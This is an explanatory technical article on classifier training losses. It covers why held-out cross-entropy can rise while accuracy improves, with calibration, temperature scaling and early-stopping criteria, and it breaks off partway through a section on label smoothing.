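# Limiting confidence in classification losses: how it regularises, and why loss can rise while predictions improve

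## Accuracy, confidence and cross-entropy

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits. Most neural-network classifiers produce a probability for every class. Engineers usually train them by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of error (a "loss") that is low when the correct class receives a high probability. Accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, is a coarser measure. If a model already picks the correct class, raising that class's probability lowers cross-entropy but does not change accuracy. Some training methods change the loss so that it is lowest when the model is confident but not certain. These methods often improve accuracy on new data, though *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) describes the theory of why they work as incomplete.

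Under ordinary cross-entropy, a model's loss on held-out examples (those kept out of training) can rise while its accuracy on them improves. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models trained repeatedly on a limited stock of text. The models' scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving after the held-out loss began to rise.

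The other observation concerns the training loss. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019) used an evolutionary search to find a loss function they named Baikal. It rises steeply as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so a more confident correct prediction has a higher loss than a less confident one. Networks trained with Baikal nevertheless reached an average test accuracy of 99.33% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 98.99% for cross-entropy.

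These effects are separate. Soudry and colleagues used the ordinary loss function in their experiment, and it behaved surprisingly on new data, whereas Baikal is itself an unusual loss function. Both effects depend on how a classifier turns scores into probabilities.

### From scores to a predicted class

For each input, a classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

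p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

In a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, a photograph might have logits of 1, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 5.367, gives probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, because adding the same number to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

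The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.506. Since a larger logit always means a larger probability, the predicted class is also the one with the largest logit. Logits of 1, 0.99 and 0 would also predict cat, with a confidence of 0.42, as would logits of 8, −2 and −5, with a confidence of 0.99995. Each of the three predictions counts as one correct answer if the photograph shows a cat and as one mistake if it shows a dog. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a classifier can score 100% accuracy without predicting the true probabilities, because accuracy depends only on the most likely class.

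### What cross-entropy measures

To compare probabilities with a label, it helps to write the label as a distribution too. A one-hot label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so "cat" becomes (1, 0, 0). The cross-entropy between a target distribution q and a prediction p is

H(q, p) = −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K),

with natural logarithms throughout. For a one-hot label every term but one vanishes, which leaves minus the log of the probability given to the labelled class. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.68 if the label is cat, 1.18 if it is dog and 1.68 if it is rabbit. A model that gave each class a third would incur 1.10 whatever the label.

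Cross-entropy has a minimum of zero and no upper limit. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and at 0.000001 it is 13.8, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average over a test set. The thesis *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) counts the lack of an upper limit as a drawback when reading training curves, because the loss, unlike accuracy, has no fixed scale.

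Two related quantities fill out the picture. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is: H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K, when every class has an equal share. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction p lies from a target q. It is the sum over classes of q_k log(q_k / p_k), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Splitting the logarithm gives

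H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q, p).

Training can change only the KL term, because the entropy of the target does not depend on the model. A one-hot label has zero entropy, so the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, and minimising it pushes the prediction towards that label. *XFEVER* (2023), a study of fact-checking across languages, uses this decomposition to explain why classifiers produce sharply peaked outputs.

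Cross-entropy is also the standard loss for learning accurate probabilities. Suppose that among photographs like the one above, 80% show cats, 15% dogs and 5% rabbits. Averaged over many of them, cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts exactly 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result that only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected loss. But a training set typically gives each photograph a single label rather than these frequencies, so a network flexible enough to treat every photograph separately can lower its training loss by moving each prediction towards certainty in its label.

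### New data, overfitting and calibration

A model in use needs to generalise, meaning perform well on examples from outside the training set. Engineers estimate how well it generalises by holding back some of their data. They use a validation set to make choices during development and a test set for the final measurement, and the held-out loss is the average loss on either. Overfitting occurs when a model learns accidental features of its training examples that other examples don't share. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), which uses a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16, while the validation loss reached its minimum around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Validation accuracy fell only from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9, so the overfitting was much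 more visible in the loss than in the accuracy.

Regularisation means changing training to help a model generalise better, even if it then fits the training data less well. The classic form adds a term to the loss, and this term grows with the size of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty act on the model's outputs instead.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. When fewer are right the model is overconfident, and when more are right it is underconfident. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps, weighting each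 bin B_m by the number of predictions it holds:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. This means the network's confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a well-trained network places most of its predictions in the highest-confidence bins, so the low-confidence bins hardly affect the result.

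A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. If 30% of all e-mails are spam, a filter that assigns every message a 0.3 chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish spam from other e-mails. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a constant classifier to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

### Multiplying the logits

The difference between accuracy and cross-entropy is clearest when all the logits of an example are multiplied by the same positive number. This widens or narrows the gaps between the logits but doesn't change their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The table shows this for the photograph with logits 1, 0.5 and 0.

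| Multiplier | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Probabilities | Predicted class | Loss if the label is cat | Loss if the label is dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | cat | 0.680 | 1.180 |
| 3 | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | cat | 0.241 | 1.741 |
| 10 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | cat | 0.007 | 5.007 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. As the multiplier increases, the loss falls almost to zero if the photograph shows a cat. If it shows a dog, the loss more than quadruples, although the mistake is the same. The entropy of the prediction drops from 1.02, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10, to 0.04. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) describes the two extremes, in which a multiplier near zero brings every probability close to 1/K and a very large one puts nearly all the probability on a single class.

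The multiplier also changes calibration. Suppose again that 80% of the photographs with these logits show cats. At a multiplier of 1 the model is underconfident by 29 percentage points, at 3 it is almost exactly calibrated, and at 10 it is overconfident by 19 points. Adjusting the multiplier after training can therefore correct calibration without changing any predicted class. Guo and colleagues use this method and call it temperature scaling.

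### Why the minimum lies at infinity

The fall in the "cat" column holds for every correctly classified example. Write y for the labelled class and c for the multiplier. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(c·z_y) turns the loss into

L(c) = log(1 + Σ exp(−c·(z_y − z_j))),

where the sum runs over all the classes j other than y. If the prediction is right, z_y is the largest logit and every gap z_y − z_j is positive. Each exponential then shrinks as c grows, and the loss shrinks with it. The loss approaches log 1, which is zero, but no finite c makes the exponentials vanish, so it never gets there.

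The slope of L(c) confirms this and shows how fast the loss falls as c increases. It equals the average of the original logits, weighted by the probabilities at multiplier c, minus the logit of the labelled class. When the prediction is correct, the labelled class has the largest logit and the average includes smaller ones, so the slope is negative at every finite c. For the cat photograph, the slope is −0.34 at a multiplier of 1, −0.13 at 3 and −0.003 at 10, so the benefit of raising confidence further shrinks quickly.

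When an example is misclassified, at least one gap is negative. Its exponential grows without limit as the multiplier c increases, and the loss eventually rises roughly in proportion to c. With three or more classes, the loss can fall first. Suppose the logits are 1, 0.9 and 0, with 0.9 for the correct label, dog, and 0 for rabbit. The loss falls from 0.92 at c = 1 to 0.88 at c = 3, because scaling first takes probability away from rabbit. It then rises to 1.31 at c = 10.

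*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a classifier has perfect training accuracy, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 strictly lowers its cross-entropy on the training set. If any example is misclassified, this no longer holds for every such number. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) concludes that further training on correctly classified examples enlarges the logits and raises the confidence. Because the loss can keep falling after the classifier stops making errors, *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes the global minimum of cross-entropy as unreachable.

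Soudry and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the weights of a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose some weights w* classify every training example correctly. From any finite weights, a small step in the direction of w* raises the correct class's score, and so lowers the loss, on every example. No finite weights can therefore minimise the loss, and gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small downhill steps, drives the loss to zero only as the weights grow without bound.

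When cross-entropy is the only term in the loss, the logits grow for as long as training continues. An image classifier trained by Soudry and colleagues made no errors on its training images at epoch 2,000, when its training loss was 0.0001. By epoch 4,000 the loss had fallen to 0.00003, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.99997 for the correct class. Agarwala and colleagues show, for a simplified linear model of training, that adding a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values is enough to create a stable end point.

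## Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves

As training continues, the logits grow, which lowers the loss on every example the classifier gets right. On held-out data, this growth also raises the loss on the examples it gets wrong, so the average loss can rise even as the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose engineers test a ten-class classifier on 100 held-out images at two points in training. At the earlier point, it gets 88 images right, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gives the true class a probability of 0.10 on the other 12. The loss is −log 0.90 = 0.105 for each correct image and −log 0.10 = 2.303 for each mistake, which averages to 0.37. At the later point, it gets 91 images right, each with a confidence of 0.999, but gives the true class a probability of only 0.000001 on the other 9. The average loss is now 1.24. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points,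 while the loss has more than tripled. If the original 88 images are among the 91, the change breaks down as follows.

| Images | Number | Loss per image, earlier | Loss per image, later | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 88 | 0.105 | 0.001 | −9.2 |
| Wrong, then right | 3 | 2.303 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Wrong both times | 9 | 2.303 | 13.816 | +103.6 |

The loss could fall by at most 0.105 on each of the 88 images that the model already classified correctly, but it could rise without limit on the nine that the model kept getting wrong. The average loss would have fallen if the model had kept a probability of about 0.017 or more on the true class of each of those nine images.

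### What gradient descent does on separable data

Soudry and colleagues showed that this pattern follows from the mathematics of a simple classifier. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and it predicts the sign of w·x, where x is the input and w the vector of weights. Its loss on an example with label y is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The weights then grow without bound, and the main theorem gives their direction and speed. After t steps of gradient descent,

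w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which y ŵ·x is at least 1 on every training example. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates and the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction. An example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, and ŵ makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible.

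For an example well on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is close to exp(−y w·x), and the example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about the same amount. Once the weights are large, this exponential is far larger for the examples nearest the boundary than for the rest. Each training step then depends almost entirely on those few examples and turns the boundary away from them.

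The logarithmic growth comes from the same exponential. If the weights equal g times ŵ, the nearest examples have a score of g and contribute a gradient of size proportional to exp(−g). g therefore grows at a rate proportional to exp(−g), which means it grows like log t. The training loss is also proportional to exp(−g), so it falls as 1/t.

A held-out example on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary, with y ŵ·x = −m, has a loss of roughly log(1 + exp(m log t)), or about m log t. Soudry and colleagues prove that one such example is enough to make the held-out loss grow at least in proportion to log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, log t doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, so the loss on the misclassified example roughly doubles, while the training loss falls by a factor of about 1,000. The direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of only 1/log t, so its remaining error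 roughly halves over the same period. The boundary can therefore keep moving, and perhaps improve, long after the training loss has become tiny.

A similar pattern appears in their image classifier from the previous section, a deep network they trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no regularisation.

| Epoch | Length of the last layer's weight vector | Training loss | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error |
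|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% |

The weights grow slowly, the training loss falls sharply and the validation loss more than doubles. The validation error falls overall, though it rises between epochs 100 and 200. Most of the improvement comes before epoch 400, while the network is still correcting mistakes on its training images. From epoch 2,000 to epoch 4,000, with no training errors left, the validation error falls only from 8.92% to 8.9%. The table is good evidence that held-out loss can rise substantially without harming accuracy, but weaker evidence that a growing margin brings large gains once the network fits its training set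 perfectly.

The theorem is also limited to linear classifiers on separable data. Soudry and colleagues extend it to deep networks only in special cases, such as when gradient descent trains a single layer and the network's units have stopped switching on and off. The theorem assumes no weight decay, the penalty on large weights that many engineers use. With a fixed penalty, the weights stay finite and generally don't point in the maximum-margin direction.

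The limit also depends on the optimiser. Adding momentum to gradient descent did not change it in experiments. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different boundary and had not reached the maximum-margin boundary after two million epochs on a small example. The result also requires a loss that keeps falling as the logits grow without bound, so it does not apply to a capped loss, under which the logits gather around a finite target.

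### A small group of persistent mistakes

The worked example assumed that a few bad mistakes cause the whole rise. A common alternative explanation is that many correct predictions become borderline, which would raise the average loss without changing the predicted classes. This can explain only a limited rise, because the top class in a ten-class problem always has a probability of at least 0.1, which caps the loss on a correct prediction at log 10, or about 2.3.

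Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-Interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, answered the question for small networks by examining each example's loss separately. They first trained 95 networks, with hidden layers 7 to 2,000 units wide, on 5,000 MNIST digits until each network classified its whole training set correctly. They compared each network at the epoch when its validation loss was lowest and the epoch when it first fitted all the training data. In the narrowest networks, validation loss rose and accuracy fell between the two epochs, which is ordinary overfitting. In the wider ones, loss and accuracy tended to rise together.

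They then trained 80 more networks with various depths, widths, batch sizes, optimisers and training-set sizes. Some were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing pictures. Loss and accuracy again rose together, most often with large networks, small training sets and the harder data.

Four of these networks served as case studies. In each, the loss fell for the great majority of validation examples but rose for a small minority, sometimes to extreme values. The loss also rose for a few training examples, but it fell again as the network learned to fit them, whereas for the validation minority it kept rising.

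Venter and colleagues examined whether the same validation examples were responsible for the rise in loss throughout training. They counted an example as an outlier in a given epoch if its loss was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The examples with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, and most other examples had never been outliers. Some of the networks' weights grew at the same time as the extreme losses. They suggest that these weights grew as the networks fitted peculiarities of individual training examples, although the timing alone does not prove it.

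A larger network behaves similarly. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 150, the average test loss rose markedly. The average loss for correctly classified images kept falling, so the increase came entirely from the misclassified ones. The entropy of the predictions fell for both groups, so the network became more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

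These averages need careful interpretation because the set of misclassified images changes during training. If the network corrects its easier mistakes first, the average loss on the remaining ones rises even if no single image's loss increases. Venter and colleagues tracked the loss on individual examples and found that it does grow.

Language models' test scores can also improve for another reason. A multiple-choice test checks which of the possible answers has the lowest loss, whereas the held-out loss is an absolute quantity. If the loss of the correct answer rises from 3 to 4 while that of its closest rival rises from 3.5 to 6, the model assigns less probability to both but chooses the correct one by a wider margin. Ni and colleagues found that the gap between correct and incorrect answers kept growing in their models after the validation loss had begun to rise. For tasks in which the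 model writes its own answer, such as programming, they only hypothesise that overconfidence about words that do not matter to the task does little damage.

### Undoing the excess confidence

Guo and colleagues connected rising held-out loss with poor calibration. They tracked the test loss and test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. After that, the loss rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27% between the epoch with the best validation loss and the epoch with the best validation error. In a separate comparison, they found that stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

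If much of the rise in held-out loss comes from logits that are too large, shrinking them should reduce the loss. Temperature scaling does this after training by dividing every logit by a single number T, the temperature. T is the inverse of the multiplier c from the previous section, so values above 1 lower confidence. Engineers choose T by freezing the network and minimising cross-entropy on held-out examples.

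Fitting the temperature T with cross-entropy on held-out data can correct the overconfidence that training with cross-entropy caused, because the held-out set usually contains mistakes. If a model makes no errors on the training set, scaling up its logits always lowers the training loss. On a held-out set with mistakes, the harm on incorrect examples eventually balances the gain on correct ones, so a specific T minimises the loss. Fitting only one number also leaves little room for overfitting.

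Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the loss is a convex function of the multiplier 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A single misclassified example in the calibration set guarantees a unique best value of T. If the model classifies every example in the set correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. This can easily happen when the set is too small, and temperature scaling then makes an overconfident model even more overconfident. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

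Guo and colleagues tested the method on 19 combinations of network and dataset. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% and the test loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the classification error stayed at 27.83%. Changing one number therefore removed about 30% of this network's test loss without changing which classes it chose.

More flexible corrections did not do better. Matrix scaling replaces T with a full matrix of weights and a constant for each class, or 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. On the same network it overfitted the validation set, raising the classification error to 38.77% and the calibration error to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes a model's class choices.

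The best temperature also rises as a network becomes more overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that it rose throughout training. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, saw the same rise in a smaller network when about 40% of the training labels were wrong. They also found that the held-out loss followed the classification error much more closely after temperature scaling than before.

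Mukhoti and colleagues point out that temperature scaling lowers confidence in correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. Earlier research also found that it does not keep a model calibrated when new data differ in kind from the calibration set.

### Whether the model is getting worse

Soudry and colleagues write that the increase in validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse". In their linear setting, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, not their length. They advise monitoring classification error on the validation set instead of the loss.

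This is reasonable advice for someone who needs only the predicted class. But the probabilities get worse, and many decisions depend on them. Suppose a doctor orders a follow-up scan whenever a classifier puts the chance of a disease above 1%. A patient with a predicted chance of 5% gets the scan. If further training triples the logits, the same patient's predicted chance falls to 0.015% and the doctor does not order the scan, although the predicted class is "healthy" in both cases. Overconfidence can also reduce a language model's chance of answering correctly when it has several attempts at a question. Guo and colleagues describe their network as gaining accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

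The class choices do not always improve, either. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as training examples. Because the labels are partly random, even the ideal classifier makes mistakes on new data. But with so many dimensions, some set of weights always fits all the training labels perfectly, including the random ones. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights without limit, although the weights that give the true probabilities are finite.

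Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting the expected loss on new data grows to infinity, and that the calibration error never shrinks to zero, however large the training set. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, its probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Classification error can also rise with further training. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error on new data were low early in training and rose once the classifier began to fit every training label. For a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error, while one that stops early needs only polynomially many. The right stopping time in these proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the proofs show that a good stopping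 time exists but not how to find it.

This does not contradict the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Gradient descent moves toward the maximum-margin boundary whether the labels are clean or random, but the quality of that boundary depends on the labels. It may be excellent if the labels are clean and the classes are well separated, but if many labels are random, it has to accommodate examples that belong on the other side. Held-out loss can rise in either case, so engineers have to measure accuracy separately.

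### Splitting the loss in two

A standard decomposition separates the part of the loss that comes from wrong confidence from the part that comes from failing to tell classes apart. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use it to study when training should end. Take all the inputs for which a model makes the same prediction p, and let C be the actual frequencies of the classes among them. The identity H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q, p) from the previous section then holds with C in place of q. Averaged over all inputs, it gives

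expected loss = average of KL(C, p) + average of H(C).

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Like the expected calibration error (ECE), it measures the mismatch between the two, but it uses KL divergence. The second term is the refinement error, which is low when the model's outputs separate the classes well, whatever probabilities are attached to those outputs.

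A two-class example shows how the terms can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has the same confidence on every image and is equally accurate whichever class it predicts.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 91% |
| Calibration error | 0.002 | 0.320 |
| Refinement error | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| Total loss | 0.369 | 0.623 |

The later model has a much higher total loss. But dividing its logits by a temperature of about 3 lowers its confidence from 0.999 to 0.91, which removes the calibration error and reduces the loss to 0.303. No adjustment of the earlier model's confidence can reduce its loss below 0.367.

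Berta and colleagues prove that, in general, the refinement error equals the lowest loss that any remapping of the model's outputs could achieve, and the calibration error equals the amount by which the best remapping would lower the loss. In practice the best remapping is unknown, so they estimate the refinement error as the held-out loss after temperature scaling.

They also work out the two terms for a two-class linear classifier where each class's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The refinement error, like the error rate, depends only on the direction of the weights. The calibration error also depends on their length and is zero at one length, which increases as the direction improves. Further training can therefore improve the direction while making the weights far too long for good calibration. In this model, temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely.

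Berta and colleagues attribute the conflict in deep networks to repeated passes over the same data. Large models trained on each example only once tend to be roughly calibrated, but fine-tuning them for several epochs on a smaller dataset can make them overconfident.

### When to stop training

Early stopping means ending training when a held-out measure stops improving. Engineers can also let training run to its planned end, save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every epoch, and keep the best one. The usual measure for both is held-out loss. If calibration gets worse while refinement is still improving, the loss reaches its minimum after calibration is at its best but before refinement is.

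Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, then correcting that checkpoint's confidence. They tested this with two kinds of image network on three datasets, training each network ten times per dataset. For their baseline, they chose the epoch by ordinary validation loss and applied temperature scaling afterwards. The new rule generally gave a lower test loss than this baseline, and improved on it more consistently than choosing by validation accuracy did.

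They also tried it on 196 tabular datasets, with two kinds of neural network and a decision-tree method. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, it helped in most cases, while choosing by accuracy often led to a poor test loss even after temperature scaling. The results on small or easy datasets were noisier and less clear.

Ranjan and colleagues reached a similar recommendation using a different method. They averaged the weights from all epochs up to a chosen point, then applied temperature scaling. They compared choosing that point by the validation results of the unmodified network with choosing it by the results after averaging and scaling. On satellite images of land use, the second approach reduced the test error from 42.7% to 39.9%. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, both gave an error of 9.1%. Temperature scaling cannot change a predicted class, so the lower error on the satellite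 images must come from averaging over a better choice of epochs. The study therefore supports judging a model in the form in which people will use it, but it does not isolate the benefit of the temperature-scaled loss.

Calibration error alone is a poor criterion for choosing a checkpoint. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE, their network was better calibrated on the test set but made significantly more mistakes. An early, inaccurate model can be well calibrated, so choosing by ECE tends to select a checkpoint from too early in training.

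Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of criteria for selecting checkpoints for class predictions in *Don't stop me now*. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They used three different training losses and judged the results by accuracy and two other measures of correct classification. For each run, they selected a checkpoint using either one of the three losses on the validation set or the measure used to judge the result. They did this both with the complete run available, up to 20,000 epochs for the tabular data, and with a rule that stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement.

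The study measured the relative shortfall in test performance compared with the best epoch of the complete run. For networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy, the table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which indicates how bad the worst cases were. C-Loss, one of the criteria in the table, is a loss with an upper limit, so a single confident mistake can add at most a fixed amount to it.

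| Data | Checkpoints available | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Complete run | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Tabular | Until 20 epochs without improvement | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Images | Complete run | 18.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Images | Until 20 epochs without improvement | 18.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

When the complete run was available, validation accuracy was a good guide. Cross-entropy did far worse on images, which would be expected if a few confident mistakes raise it while accuracy is still improving. C-Loss did well on images, which fits the same explanation because its upper limit keeps those mistakes from dominating the average.

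Accuracy was a less reliable signal for stopping. It changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary, so it can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still learning, which causes the stopping rule to end training too early. The worst such failure involved image networks trained with C-Loss and judged by macro-F1, an average score that counts every class equally. Selecting by macro-F1 from the complete run gave a 95th-percentile shortfall of 3.7%, compared with 97.2% when macro-F1 was also used to decide when to stop.

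Apicella and colleagues found no criterion that was best in every setting. They did not test the temperature-scaled loss, and they evaluated only the predicted classes, whereas Berta and colleagues focused mainly on the quality of the probabilities. The evidence favours choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy for someone who needs only the predicted class and can complete the full training run. If the probabilities will be used, it favours choosing by the loss after temperature scaling, at least when the validation set is reasonably large.

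## Label smoothing and the confidence penalty: where the loss is lowest

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty change the training loss, whereas temperature scaling and early stopping leave it as it is and deal with excess confidence separately. With either change, the loss for a single example is lowest at a finite logit gap rather than an infinite one, so a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a less confident correct prediction.

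### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). They gave two reasons for limiting confidence. First, a network that learns to give full probability to the label of every training example may not generalise. Second, cross-entropy drives the largest logit far above the others, although its gradient on any one logit always lies between −1 and 1. They argued that this combination makes the network less able to adapt, since small steps take a long time to close a large gap.

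Their remedy replaces the one-hot label q with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

q′_k = (1 − ε) q_k + ε/K.

This is the average result of keeping the original label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise drawing a new one from all K classes. Since the draw can return the original class, the labelled class has a target of 1 − ε + ε/K. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which gave the labelled class a target of 0.9001 and every other class a target of 0.0001.

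Some researchers, including Mukhoti and colleagues, divide ε among only the other K − 1 classes, which leaves exactly 1 − ε for the labelled class. With ε = 0.1, the labelled class then has a target of 0.90 however many classes there are, whereas dividing ε among all K classes gives it 0.91 for ten classes and 0.95 for two. Values of ε from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

The identity H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q, p) shows where the smoothed loss is lowest. The KL term vanishes only when the prediction equals the target, so the best prediction gives the labelled class 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class ε/K. A logit gap is the log of a ratio of probabilities, which makes the best gap

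log((1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)) = log(K(1 − ε)/ε + 1).

For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class has probability 0.91 and its logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or 4.51. The loss at that point is the entropy of the target, −0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.50, so even a perfect fit has a training loss of 0.50 rather than zero. For the ImageNet settings, this floor is 1.01. Ordinary cross-entropy at the ten-class optimum is only 0.09, so loss curves with and without smoothing can't be compared directly.

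The next table gives both losses for ten classes when the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the labelled class | Logit gap | Cross-entropy | Smoothed loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 2.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.91 | 4.51 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 6.79 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 9.10 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 0.999999 | 16.01 | 0.000001 | 1.44 |

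With label smoothing, a correct prediction at 0.999 has a higher loss than one at 0.6. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the labelled logit is p_y − 1, which is always negative, so gradient descent keeps raising the logit. Smoothing changes this gradient to p_y − 0.91, which is positive when p_y is above 0.91, so gradient descent then lowers the logit.

As the logit gap widens, the smoothed loss falls steeply to its minimum and then rises slowly. It falls by up to 0.91 per unit of gap when confidence is far too low, but rises by at most 0.09 per unit when confidence is too high. On a graph against probability, the rise looks almost vertical near 1, because probabilities just below 1 cover an unlimited range of gaps. On a graph against the logit gap, the rise is gradual and close to a straight line.

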